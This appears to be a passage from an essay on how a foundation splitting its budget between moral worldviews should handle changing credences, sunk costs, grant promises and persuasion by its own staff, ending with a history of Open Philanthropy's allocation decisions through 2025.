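But adding can force a worldview into debt. If the human-centred bucket had held only 10% of the savings when its credence fell by 20 points, it would have ended up at minus 10%, owing money to the other buckets even though the director still had 30% credence in it.

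Multiplying also causes a problem with debt, because a bucket that owes 10 units will owe 20 if credence in its worldview doubles. A bucket with no savings stays at zero however much credence in its worldview rises, and a newly discovered worldview has no savings to multiply. Adding works for new worldviews, since one that gets 10% credence gets 10% of the savings from the worldviews that lost credence.

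The comment ends with three minimum conditions.

- A worldview shouldn't lose savings unless credence in it has fallen.
- A worldview that had savings, and in which the director still has some credence, shouldn't end up with nothing or in debt.
- Savings should move in the same direction as credence and by a comparable amount, and a worldview that loses almost all its credence should give up almost all its savings.

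None of the rules so far meets all the conditions. Resetting breaks the first, since a bucket with 40% of the savings would fall to 35% if credence in its worldview rose from 30% to 35%. Multiplying breaks it too, as in the example of the long-term bucket. Adding breaks the second condition by creating debts. It can also break the third, because if the director gave up the animal-inclusive worldview completely, its credence would fall by 30 points but its bucket would keep 10% of the savings. The comment suggests adding without letting any bucket fall below zero, then averaging the result with that of multiplying. Worldviews with unchanged credence would still lose money.

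A rule that the comment doesn't consider does better. When a worldview loses a fraction of its credence, its bucket loses the same fraction of its savings, which go to the worldviews that gained credence, in proportion to their gains. The human-centred worldview has lost two fifths of its credence, so its bucket loses two fifths of its 40 points. That leaves the buckets with 24%, 56% and 20%. A bucket that is already in debt loses nothing and keeps its debt, which is consistent with the comment's view that a fall in credence shouldn't normally shift a worldview's debts onto others.

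| Rule | Savings of 40/40/20 become | Savings of 10/70/20 become |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to current credences | 30/50/20 | 30/50/20 |
| Multiply and rescale | 21.7/60.2/18.1 | 4.2/81.8/14.0 |
| Add the change in points | 20/60/20 | −10/90/20 |
| Give up a matching fraction | 24/56/20 | 6/74/20 |

Giving up a matching fraction meets the first two conditions and most of the third. In the last column, the animal-inclusive worldview gains 20 points of credence but only 4 points of savings, because the human-centred bucket had little left to transfer. This weakness seems acceptable, since new income will still be divided according to the new credences.

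The rule also makes the savings depend on the path the director's credences took. Suppose they return to 50%, 30% and 20%. The animal-inclusive bucket gives up two fifths of its 56%, and the savings become 46.4%, 33.6% and 20%. Adding or multiplying would have restored the original 40%, 40% and 20%. If her credences kept switching back and forth, the savings after each return would approach 50%, 30% and 20%, and the saver would lose its whole advantage.

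Two foundations with the same credences can reasonably have different balances if their buckets saved different amounts. A difference that arises only because one director wavered is much harder to justify. To limit such differences, a foundation could use a band for savings as well as for shares.

No rule can remove every incentive to spend early. If a worldview must give up savings when it loses credence, its agent can avoid the loss by spending them first. If it may keep them, it can go on spending even after the director has rejected it. One compromise is to reduce a worldview's savings by the same proportion as its credence falls. A worldview whose credence falls from 0.5 to 0.3 would keep 60% of its savings, and one whose credence stays the same or rises would keep all of them.

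### A half-built project

Savings are easy to divide, but a half-finished building is worth little to anyone. Suppose the animal-inclusive bucket is building a training centre for farmers who want to stop keeping hens in cages. It has spent 30 units, needs another 30 to finish, and could sell the unfinished building for 6. The director's credence in the animal-inclusive worldview then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the bucket's income falls from 50 units a year to 20.

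The low cost of finishing the centre is a reason to finish it, but the 30 units already spent are not in themselves a reason. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, illustrates the difference with someone who has a $100 opera ticket and wants to go, but who would stay at home if they had no ticket and had to pay $1,000 at the door. The earlier purchase affects their choice only because it makes going cheaper now. On Doody's definition, people honour sunk costs if they continue with something they would have given up had they not already spent the money, with everything else the same. The director can apply this test by asking whether the foundation should finish the centre if a stranger had given it to them half-built.

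Suppose returns on the bucket's ordinary grants are logarithmic and it plans ten years ahead. If it sells the building, it has 206 units for ordinary grants, or 20.6 a year. If it finishes the centre, it has 170, or 17 a year. Over ten years, the lower spending reduces the value of those grants by 10 × ln(20.6/17) = 1.92. When the bucket spent 50 units a year, the last unit added 1/50, or 0.02, in value. The finished centre therefore has to be worth at least 1.92/0.02 = 96 units valued at that earlier rate. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

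| Bucket's yearly income | Finish if the centre is worth more than | Start from nothing if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 37 | 64 |
| 20 units | 96 | 178 |

If the centre is worth 80, it was a good project to start, but the animal-inclusive agent should now abandon it. If it is worth 120, the agent should finish it but wouldn't start such a project today. The fall in credence matters only because it leaves less money in the agent's bucket. The agent is still as sure as ever that hens count, but it can now afford only its best options.

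These figures assume that the bucket pays the whole bill. If the foundation paid the remaining 30 units from its general budget, the other worldviews would contribute 24 of them and might get nothing they value in return, so they have no reason to agree. They might lend the money if the builder wants it at once, but they would probably ask for first claim on the bucket's future income, in case credence in its worldview falls again.

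The whole foundation approved the centre, which is arguably a reason to share the bill. But sharing it would encourage each bucket to choose projects with small first payments and large later ones, since other buckets would bear part of the cost if its credence fell. Charging the bucket that chose the project avoids this.

Sometimes a poorer bucket doesn't have enough money to finish a project at all. Lloyd describes a similar limit on Kathleen's career. If climate research is only available as a full-time job, the climate agent may be unable to buy enough of the health agent's hours. In that case, Kathleen works as a software developer, and each agent donates its part of her earnings. The animal-inclusive agent might have to sell the building and spend the money on smaller grants.

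People also make the opposite mistake and stop when they should finish. Doody describes experiments by Chip Heath in which people became reluctant to continue once a project's total cost exceeded its value, even when stopping would probably lose them more. Suppose the director's credences hadn't changed, the centre was worth 75, and the remaining bill rose from 30 units to 50. The total cost would then be 80, more than the centre is worth, but finishing would cost the equivalent of only about 59, so the bucket should still fund it.

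Past spending can still affect how much money the bucket has. If shares apply to a ten-year total, the 30 units count towards the bucket's share and reduce what it is still due. This isn't a sunk-cost mistake, because it concerns who owns the remaining money, not what the owner should buy with it.

### Can past effort count?

Some philosophers think past effort can be a reason to finish something. Thomas Kelly defends this view in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), arguing that what we do now can redeem what people did earlier. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reprints an example in which other people have made large sacrifices for something valuable, and we may not want those sacrifices to have been in vain. According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), Kelly aims less to defend honouring sunk costs as such than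 to show that acts people describe that way can be rational.

Suppose campaigners have worked on the training centre for ten years at low pay. The director can't give them those years back, but she can affect whether their work contributed to anything. If she cares about that, she wants a future in which their effort helps bring about what they hoped for, and she isn't mistaken about which losses she can still avoid.

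But Kelly's reason applies only if the goal is valuable, and the director now has only 20% credence in the worldview on which it is. If hens don't count morally, finishing the centre may redeem nothing and just use up more people's time. So this reason should be weighed by the animal-inclusive bucket's standards. It could tip a close decision, for example by raising the centre's value from 90 units to 100, but it gives the bucket no claim on the other worldviews' money. The foundation could also honour the campaigners' work by giving the building to a funder who still believes in it.

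Doody's argument is about reputation. He says people suffer "diachronic misfortune" when their choices lead to a result they like less than another they could have reached. Someone who buys an opera ticket and then stays at home has plainly suffered this. If they go, they can still tell a believable story in which everything went to plan. Doody thinks we have good reason to care about such stories, because we depend on cooperation and want others to see us as reliable partners.

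A foundation depends on its reputation too. But Doody explains that people feel no pressure to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day because everyone can see that it isn't raining, so wearing the coat would hide nothing. Similarly, if a foundation has published its new credences, everyone knows that it has changed its mind, and finishing the centre wouldn't make it look as though it had meant to do so all along. If it has kept the change secret, finishing the centre might protect its image, but it would also mislead the people who plan around its intentions.

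Another argument for continuing applies when the director can't rank her options. IESE, a business school, summarises work by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie on people with incomplete preferences. Such people may have to choose arbitrarily, but sticking with the choice can then be rational because it keeps their decisions consistent and gives them some stability. A director who couldn't say whether nets or hens deserved the next grant would have reason to stay with whichever she had picked. This argument gives little support for continuing the training centre, since a fall in credence from 0.5 to 0.2 is a clear reason to reconsider.

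### Promises to people outside the foundation

A promise is a stronger reason to keep paying than past spending is. Suppose the foundation has promised a hen-welfare group 8 units a year for three years, and the group has rented an office, hired staff and turned down another funder. If the director's credence in the animal-inclusive worldview falls to 0.2, that worldview's bucket still receives 20 units a year, which easily covers the promise. If the credence falls to 0.05, the bucket receives only 5 units a year, 3 fewer than the foundation promised.

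The foundation should still pay, and the other buckets should cover the shortfall. The group relied on the foundation's promise and had no reason to study its internal accounts. Someone who thinks hens have no moral importance can still think it wrong to break a promise to people who work on their behalf. Most worldviews support keeping promises, so the case for paying can hold even if credence in the animal-inclusive worldview drops to zero. The case for finishing the training centre is less secure because it depends mostly on one worldview.

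The other buckets should treat the 3 units a year as a loan to the animal-inclusive bucket. Otherwise an agent could take money from the others by signing generous agreements shortly before it expected to lose credence. If the animal-inclusive worldview never recovers, the lenders will lose their money, but that risk comes with letting any bucket make promises in the foundation's name.

How much the foundation owes depends partly on what the group has done because of the promise. If it hasn't hired anyone or refused other money, ending the grant with early notice may do little harm. If it has signed a three-year lease, stopping after one year could leave it worse off than if the foundation had never offered a grant. Some people think compensation for such losses is enough, while others think a promise entitles the group to the full 24 units. The foundation can avoid much of this dispute by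 stating at the start how it may end a grant, for example with a year's notice and an exit grant.

### Binding later budgets

If promises still bind a foundation after its credences change, a worldview's agent can use them to preserve that worldview's influence. Suppose the foundation has 100 units to spend each year, and the agent for the animal-inclusive bucket, which has a 50% share, signs ten-year grants worth 40 units a year. Credence in that worldview then drops to 0.2. The grants still take 40% of the yearly budget, twice what the director would now give. If returns are logarithmic and each worldview values only its own cause, this wastes the equivalent of 8.7 units a year. If the grants had been worth 30 units a year, the excess over the director's preferred 20 units would have been half as large, but the waste would have fallen by more than half, to 2.5 units.

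Tabellini and Alesina mention a finding by the economist Amihai Glazer that voters who are unsure how later votes will go tend to invest too much in long-lasting public projects. A bucket's staff could easily do the same without bad intent, because they believe in the work, know their share may fall, and see a long grant as good planning.

Limits on long commitments should protect worldviews that may later gain credence, but they should not ban such commitments entirely, because some of the best projects need many years of steady funding.

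The limit on promises could depend on how far credence is likely to fall. If credence drifts at random by about 5 points in a typical year, as in the calculation of the best band, it typically moves 5√t points over t years. A bucket could be allowed to promise only what it would still receive if credence fell by twice that much. With a 50% share of 100 units a year, it could promise 40 units for next year, 30 for the fourth year and 20 for the ninth. In any one of those years, its promises would have about a one in forty chance of exceeding its income. A sudden loss of credence would make the real risk higher, so promises for distant years should also include a right to end them with notice.

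Under this limit, small buckets can promise little. A bucket with a 20% share could promise only 10 units for next year and nothing for the fourth year. The foundation should therefore also let buckets commit money they already have. For example, a small bucket could save 10 units a year for four years and then set aside the 40 units to pay a research group 4 units a year for a decade.

Setting money aside for a recipient is another way to avoid giving up savings when credence falls. The board could allow this only when the recipient needs a long commitment, and require some of the unspent money to be returned if credence in the worldview collapses. A return requirement makes the commitment less valuable to the recipient, so the board has to decide how much security the project needs.

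The foundation should choose any limits before anyone knows which worldviews would benefit from breaking them. In Tabellini and Alesina's model, voters who don't yet know how the borrowed money will be spent all favour a balanced budget. Once they know, each majority would like to bind later majorities but not itself. The rule therefore lasts only if repealing it takes more than a simple majority. The online comment on Lloyd's paper proposes a similar precaution for redistributing savings. The agents would vote on the rule as if they didn't know their own credences or savings, so that the rule wouldn't be skewed towards a few popular worldviews.

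A foundation's board could adopt its limits in this spirit and require a two-thirds vote to change them. That requirement would make it harder to respond to unforeseen events, as Tabellini and Alesina warn about budget rules. If a hen-welfare project needed 40 units a year for ten years and was far better than any alternative, the animal-inclusive agent would have to persuade two-thirds of the board, including people who expected to have better uses for the money later.

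## Influencing the credences that will set future shares

Staff who can't bind later budgets can still try to change the credences that will set them. If the foundation spends 100 units a year and shares follow credences, each percentage point of credence that the animal-inclusive worldview gains brings its bucket another unit a year. The bucket's staff could reasonably spend some of their money on raising that credence instead of on helping hens.

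A worldview's supporters can influence future credences in three ways. They can produce evidence, for example by paying philosophers to review the argument that chickens matter morally. They can influence which questions researchers study, perhaps by steering them towards what chickens feel and away from whether those feelings matter morally. Or they can change who judges, by hiring colleagues, training students and choosing the director's advisers. They can do all of this in good faith, believing that their worldview is right and that others haven't considered it properly.

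### Honest studies and rational judges

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether an honest study can benefit its designer when the judge is rational and knows what the designer wants. In their example, a judge thinks a defendant has a 0.3 probability of being guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the tests and witnesses and must report whatever they show, but he can still get a conviction 60% of the time.

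Suppose the director has 0.3 credence in the animal-inclusive worldview, and her board gives hens the whole budget if that credence reaches 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The hen bucket's staff design a review panel that always approves the argument for counting hens if the worldview is right, and approves it with probability x if the worldview is wrong. After an approval, the director's credence should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x), which is at least 0.5 as long as x is no more than 3/7. The staff therefore choose the highest such value, x = 3/7. The panel then approves the argument with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and hens get the whole budget whenever it does.

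If the panel rejects the argument, her credence drops to zero, so her expected credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This equals her present credence, as Bayes' rule requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer who can choose any study faces no other constraint.

Under proportional following, the expected share equals the expected credence, so no study can raise it above 30%. A designer gains only under a rule where a rise in credence adds more to the share than an equally likely fall takes away. The table compares the rules on this basis. The example with a threshold at 0.5 comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow, and the other figures follow from their method.

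| Rule, when credence is 0.3 | Expected share for hens with no study | With the study that suits the hen bucket best |
|---|---|---|
| Share equals credence | 30% | 30% |
| Close a quarter of the gap each year, starting at 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Reset to credence at fixed dates, starting at 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Band of 10 points either side, starting at 30% | 30% | 38.75% |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness, square-root returns | 15.5% | 36.2% |
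| Whole budget to hens at a credence of 0.5 or more | 0% | 60% |

Partial adjustment and scheduled reviews are as safe as following, because they delay changes in credence without favouring rises over falls. The band is less safe. The best study for the hen bucket has a 12.5% chance of proving the worldview right and an 87.5% chance of lowering the director's credence to 0.2. Success raises the bucket's share to 100%, but failure leaves it at 30%, because 0.2 is still just inside the band. The band therefore rewards buckets for choosing studies with a small chance of a very favourable result, because it ignores moderate falls in credence. The gain lasts only until the share next resets, so combining the band with a full reset every few years would limit it.

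Staff may also care about what their programme can do with its share, not just the share's expected size. When returns diminish, a programme loses more from a cut than it gains from an equal increase. A programme head who shares the director's credences and mainly wants to protect the programme would therefore prefer that nobody did a decisive study. So proportional following removes the incentive to commission slanted studies but can leave an incentive to prevent informative ones.

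### When the designer can still gain

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the designer starts with the same credences as the judge, but people who chose to work for hens are unlikely to share the director's credences. Suppose a campaigner has 0.9 credence in the animal-inclusive worldview and the director has 0.3. They agree that a panel would approve the argument with probability 0.9 if the worldview is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. Approval would raise the director's credence to 0.49, and rejection would lower it to 0.07. The campaigner thinks the probability of approval is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so she expects the director's credence to end up at about 0.43 on average. Theory-agents are certain of their theories, so they are even more confident that fair evidence will favour them.

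This gives little reason to distrust the study. The campaigner expects to gain because she expects the truth to come out, and if she is wrong, the panel probably won't help her side.

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a less innocent possibility, in which someone chooses what a study will reveal so as to move another person's estimate further from her own. In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. He gives the three values probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so his estimate is 1.7. She gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so hers is 1.1. She therefore expects a full study to lower his estimate. But she expects a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 to raise it to 1.8 on average, because she thinks there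 is a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, in which case his estimate will rise to 1.83.

The study is truthful, and the bureaucrat understands it, but it groups the best case with the worst, and he thinks the best case is much more likely than she does. Alonso and Câmara show that when there are at least three possibilities, a designer can almost always find such a study. For the foundation, it might be a study that tests only whether a hen has a middling moral weight, so that "very high" and "zero" give the same result. The director can protect herself by asking for the most detailed results the study can provide.

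Hidden selection causes more damage. Suppose whoever runs the hen bucket secretly commissions three independent panels with the same 0.9 and 0.4 approval rates, and reports an approval if any of them gives one. On the director's credences, the chance of at least one approval is 0.3 × 0.999 + 0.7 × 0.784 = 0.85. If she believes there was only one panel, an approval moves her to 0.49, and her credence averaged over both possible reports rises from 0.3 to about 0.43. The campaigner expected the same gain from a fair panel, but whoever runs the bucket can get it without believing in its worldview. If the director knows about all three panels, an approval moves her only to 0.35 and three rejections move her almost to zero, so her average credence stays at 0.3.

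The effect of concealment therefore depends on whether the director knows which studies took place. In one variant of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the designer can withhold results but can't fake them, and the judge knows which study the designer chose. The outcomes are the same as when the designer has to report everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that an honest, openly designed study is at least as good for the designer as any other way of communicating with a rational judge. Concealment gives a bucket an extra advantage only if the director fails to allow for it.

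Kamenica (2019) notes that the theory concerns decision-makers who understand how information is generated. Real directors often won't understand this. Alonso and Câmara mention judges who don't realise that the person choosing the study already had private information. A director makes a similar mistake if she hears a moving lecture on hens and doesn't ask why her staff invited that lecturer rather than another.

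### Choosing the judges

In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to ask interested staff for their credences in each worldview and calculate the medians. Suppose seven people put their credence in the long-term worldview at 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which gives a median of 0.4. If the long-term bucket then grows and Open Philanthropy hires four specialists for it, each with a credence of 0.7, the median rises to 0.6 though nobody has changed their mind.

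A growing bucket will naturally hire people who believe in its work, and their credences can shift the staff median in its favor. The foundation could give each worldview's staff a fixed number of votes, but someone would have to decide how many. Open Philanthropy left the final decision to its funders, who would see summaries of the staff's reasoning. This stops hiring from changing the shares automatically, although the funders still depend on the staff for much of what they know.

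The same difficulty arises with outside advisers. A commenter in *Criticism thread: what things should OpenPhil improve on* complained that grantmakers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, end up trusting only those very close to them. The commenter attributed this to centralised power and the community's norms about conflicts of interest. This is one person's view of technical grants, but the same could plausibly happen with moral questions, where a funder can't check its advisers against results.

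### Expert opinion and its funder

A funder can also change the opinion of an entire field. Karnofsky explained in 2018 that he had come to put more weight on the long-term worldview partly because the people he found most knowledgeable and reflective about effective altruism tended to favour it. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and Open Philanthropy was paying to help it grow. If those grants increased support for the long-term worldview, and Open Philanthropy then treated that support as a reason to make more grants, part of its evidence would have been a result of its own spending.

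The dates are evidence against this explanation of his change of mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky recalled first meeting these people in 2007. They directed him to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the best way to do good was to reduce existential risks, which could destroy humanity's potential. So they held this view long before Open Philanthropy could have paid anyone to hold it.

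He wasn't easily persuaded, either. He enjoyed the group's way of arguing and saw that as a possible weakness. In 2012 he published a long criticism of its best-known research organisation, now called MIRI, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made similar arguments, and the warm response surprised him. He had also assumed that learning more would move him towards conventional opinion, but it moved him further away. These failed predictions are good evidence that he was learning something, though they concern AI and the community's judgement more than the moral importance of future people.

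The money mostly followed the change in opinions. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that his new opinions had turned him from a sceptic of funding effective altruist organisations into an advocate. It is also normal for the people who have thought longest about a sound argument to accept it. If a director had to ignore everyone who agreed with her, she could learn very little from experts.

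However, the same documents give some grounds for worry. Karnofsky called the community the nearest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group" and valued it as a source of strong job candidates. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind. Nick Beckstead, a housemate and colleague, led the grants for growing the community. Karnofsky also thought that supporting people who deeply share a philanthropist's values was among the best uses of philanthropy. That may well be a good way to get work done, but it makes their later agreement less informative.

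The experts were also a self-selected group before there was any funding. People who become experts in effective altruism have usually accepted that they should do as much good as possible and should trust explicit reasoning even when it leads to strange conclusions. These premises favour the long-term worldview, and people who doubt them are less likely to join. Agreement within the community is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with varied starting points.

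Later grants probably made the problem bigger. Claire, the head of Open Philanthropy's team for building the long-term part of the movement, reported in 2022 that the team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021 and over $65 million so far in 2022. The money came from the budget for long-term causes. She said the grants were meant to address a shortage of people to do the work, which is a good reason, and she didn't mention trying to win a larger share for those causes. But the grants would increase the number of people with that worldview whatever their purpose.

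Claire worried that many newcomers would adopt the community's beliefs without being able to evaluate and criticise them, and she wanted to fund more training in careful thinking. Her team's evidence of success has a related weakness. The team asked people what had helped them into their present work, and most of them were doing work that the team's own advisers considered promising. Their answers can show whether the grants produced the workers the funder wanted, but not whether the funder was right to want them.

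The critical essay *Effective altruism is self-recommending* makes the more general accusation that GiveWell tracked its impact by the attention and money it attracted, and that Open Philanthropy then built on the resulting trust without a record of measured benefits. According to the essay, Open Philanthropy's largest donor relied mostly on the organization's own opinion of how well it was doing. The essay criticizes untested predictions, not moral credences, but its complaint would apply to credences if a funder paid to find people who agreed with it and then took their number as a sign that it was right.

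Such a loop could magnify a change in credence slightly or greatly, depending on how strongly credences respond to expert support and expert support responds to shares. Suppose shares follow credences, the director's credence rises by 0.3 points for each point that expert support rises, and each extra point of share raises expert support by half a point. A new argument that would raise her credence by 10 points on its own then raises it by 10 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 11.8 points in total. If her credence instead rose by 0.5 points for each point of expert support, and expert support rose point for point with the share, the total rise would be 20 points. The loop also magnifies falls, but something else must cause the original change.

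On this evidence, funding probably explains little of Karnofsky's shift by 2018. Treating the community's agreement after 2019 as new evidence would be riskier, because by then the long-term budget was paying for much of the community's growth. It would be better to compare the opinions of people who joined before the grants with those of later recruits, and with those of people who know the arguments but have never sought the money.

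### Safeguards and their costs

If the research budget belongs to no bucket, the people running the buckets can't decide alone which questions get studied. The budget can pay for studies that a cautious programme head would rather avoid, and for research into unlikely worldviews, which Lloyd's theory-agents would undervalue. The foundation could let advocates of each worldview propose the same number of questions, whatever its share, so that those with a large bucket couldn't set the whole agenda. The direct cost may be small, since in 2018 Karnofsky was open to funding research on the merits of different worldviews but expected to find relatively few chances to do so. The greater danger is that people who want to sway the credences would try to influence whoever runs the budget.

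Reviewers who aren't paid by any bucket have less reason to favor one, unless they hope for a grant or a job from it later. But they may also know less. Karnofsky concluded that no established academic field had the relevant expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that the people who had thought hardest about those risks were mostly inside the community. A rule against affiliated reviewers would have excluded those people. The foundation could instead have them give evidence to a panel of outsiders, who would decide more slowly but have less at stake.

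Outside review also needs continued funding. *Effective altruism is self-recommending* recounts that in 2012 MacAskill urged GiveWell to commission independent reviews of its recommendations from two leading development economists. GiveWell stopped its formal external reviews in August 2013, citing their cost, its limited capacity and the scrutiny it was already receiving, but said that it intended to resume them eventually. A foundation that wants such reviews to continue through a busy year should probably commit the money beforehand.

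In an adversarial review, the foundation pays someone to find what is wrong with a bucket's evidence. This helps to expose missing studies and badly framed questions, which a study's author has little reason to point out. Both sides need similar budgets, or the richer side will hire better critics. Adversarial reviews can also waste money if the shares depend on a threshold. After the lenient panel approves the argument for hens, the director's credence in the hen worldview is exactly 0.5. Staff of the human-centred bucket could then commission a study with a 98% chance of lowering it to 0.49 and a 2% chance of proving the hen worldview right. Staff of the hen bucket would want to reply with another study, and neither side would have much reason to stop. With proportional shares, staff who have the same credences as the director would not expect more studies to increase their bucket's share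 on average.

The easiest safeguard is to record the current credences, the study's design, and the change in credences that each possible result would justify before the study begins. Nobody can decide afterwards that a disappointing result was irrelevant. The foundation also needs to list every study that a bucket starts, because otherwise it would not learn about the three secret panels. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone.

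A director can also use these records to check whether a bucket's studies have raised her credence by more than chance would explain. She can't expect a study to raise her credence on average, whoever commissions it. If 25 studies of unrelated questions each moved it by about 10 points up or down, the average change should be within about 4 points of zero 95% of the time. If the average rise was larger than that, the most likely explanations are that the bucket's staff were selecting results or knew something she didn't.

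Registration works less well for moral arguments than for drug trials. A new argument often persuades people as they read it, before anyone can record a forecast, and the director may not know how likely a bad argument was to sound convincing. She can still write down her credence at the start of a scheduled debate, then wait a few months before moving any money to see whether the change lasts. The delay is a real loss if the argument is correct.

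Limits on advocacy are the most dangerous of these safeguards, because an honest moral argument is also an attempt to influence credences. People who believe in a worldview usually know the best arguments for it. If the foundation forbade them to make their case, it would protect the director's existing views, and unpopular worldviews would lose the most. The campaigner with 0.9 credence may be right about hens, and the director is unlikely to find out without hearing her arguments.

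A narrower limit would restrict paying for agreement but leave argument alone. The director can examine an argument herself, whoever funded it, but when she relies on a person's judgement, she has to ask how that person came to advise her. So bucket staff could publish and argue freely, as long as others could reply, but they couldn't choose or give grants to the people whose credences set the shares. The long-term bucket could still train the researchers it needs for its work. The director wouldn't treat the number of those researchers who agree with the bucket as evidence, but she should give any new argument from them the same hearing as anyone else's.

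## How one large funder has revised its buckets

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has changed its buckets several times. In 2018 it expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for long-term causes and about 10% for straightforward charity. It also planned a substantial sum for farm animals and left the remainder open. It hasn't published the credences behind these figures, but it has usually explained its changes in public.

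The table sorts those explanations by the four causes of a changed budget: moral credences, empirical beliefs, money and opportunities. Funder preference is a fifth cause, because Moskovitz and Tuna decide how to use their own fortune.

| Date | Decision | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Expects at least 50% for long-term causes and about 10% for straightforward charity | Moral credence, empirical belief, opportunities |
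| November 2021 | $300M for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100M in 2020, with $500M planned for each of the next two years | Opportunities, money, a moral judgement |
| July 2022 | $350M for GiveWell's recommendations instead of $500M | Less money, partly offset by better opportunities |
| November 2022 | Pauses most new long-term grants until late January 2023 | Opportunities, money |
| October 2023 | $300M for GiveWell's recommendations over three years | Money, opportunities |
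| March 2024 | Reports a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over a few years | Money, opportunities, empirical belief |
| June 2024 | Good Ventures leaves several small areas | Funder preference |
| December 2025 | $175M for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 | Money, empirical belief, opportunities, funder preference |

### More money for GiveWell

Open Philanthropy tripled its support for GiveWell's recommendations while Alexander Berger was running it jointly with Karnofsky. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) gave four reasons. First, GiveWell had found many more programmes worth funding. Second, Open Philanthropy expected to have more money and other donors to give more to similar work. Third, it had come to value saving lives more relative to raising incomes. Fourth, after studying how these factors interact, it had lowered its "bar" for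 GiveWell's recommendations by about 20%. The bar is the cost-effectiveness a grant must reach for the funder to make it now rather than save the money.

Among the reasons the funder gave after 2018, only its higher value on saving lives was a change in its moral views. This change affected how it compared two benefits to humans, so it could move money towards GiveWell without any worldview gaining or losing credence.

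Berger also said that large changes in Open Philanthropy's assets, funding bar or other opportunities could change the planned $500 million a year, but modest swings in GiveWell's other fundraising wouldn't. This was a simple advance agreement, though he didn't mention credences. He preferred a planned sum to a promise to fund everything above a fixed bar. He reasoned that if GiveWell suddenly found $5 billion of good opportunities instead of $500 million, Open Philanthropy's own staff would probably find many more too, so the bar ought to rise.

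### How a market fall changed the shares

Within eight months, a fall in the stock market had cut the available assets by about 40%. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, explained the response by imagining a list of every grant the organisation could make over the next 50 years, ranked by cost-effectiveness. The organisation would fund grants from the top of the list until the money ran out. The bar is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant it can afford, so having less money raises the bar.

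A higher bar affects some programmes much more than others. In Berger and Favaloro's example, the first $10 million for a bed-net charity does 1,100 times as much good as giving the money to people who earn $50,000 a year, and the next $10 million does 1,000 times as much. For research on malaria treatments, the figure falls from 2,000 to 500 because there are few suitable scientists to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the net charity loses its second $10 million. The researchers keep their first $10 million and would not have received a second under either bar. Nets fall from two-thirds of the combined budget to half, although the estimate of how much good they do has not changed.

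By this reasoning, GiveWell's budget should have fallen by more than 40%. It ended up only 30% below the plan because GiveWell had found at least $600 million of opportunities that were eight or more times as good as giving cash to the global poor, while Open Philanthropy had expected $430 million. The model was consistent with anything from $250 million to $450 million. In July, Open Philanthropy committed to a sum near the middle of that range, so that other donors' gifts wouldn't simply reduce its own.

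When the imagined director lost half her money, her two worldviews kept the same shares of what remained. Open Philanthropy was instead comparing its health and wellbeing programmes against a single bar, so a market fall could change each programme's share.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy paused most new long-term grants. Karnofsky's *Some comments on recent FTX related events* explained that the organisation would still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet its future standard for funding, keep its existing commitments, and fund core grantees that would otherwise face serious disruption. Open calls for applications stayed open, but staff would delay evaluating most new applications.

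The pause lasted less than three months. Karnofsky's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* attributed the higher funding bar that followed to the fall in Meta's share price, the growth of the community seeking grants, and more projects competing for the same money. Some projects that Open Philanthropy would once have funded would get less or nothing.

In the longer run, the collapse strengthened the case for giving more to these causes. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars. Losing that money more than halved the expected future funding for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns are logarithmic, so it expected an extra dollar in the field to do more than twice as much good as before.

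The effect on shares can be large. Suppose a director has 100 units to give and 0.5 credence in each of two worldviews, returns are logarithmic, and another donor gives 60 units to the long-term cause. She therefore wants the two causes to receive equal totals, so she gives 20 units to the long-term cause and 80 to the other. If the other donor stops giving, she gives 50 to each, which raises her long-term share by 30 percentage points even though her credences haven't changed.

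### The 2023 review

The fall in assets also led Open Philanthropy to review how it divided money between its two portfolios, one for long-term causes and one for health and wellbeing (including that of farm animals). Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that roughly 70% of all funding to date had gone to health and wellbeing and 30% to long-term causes. A lack of good opportunities had been the main limit on long-term spending. He promised an updated "house view" on the division by the end of 2023 and a plan for revising it later.

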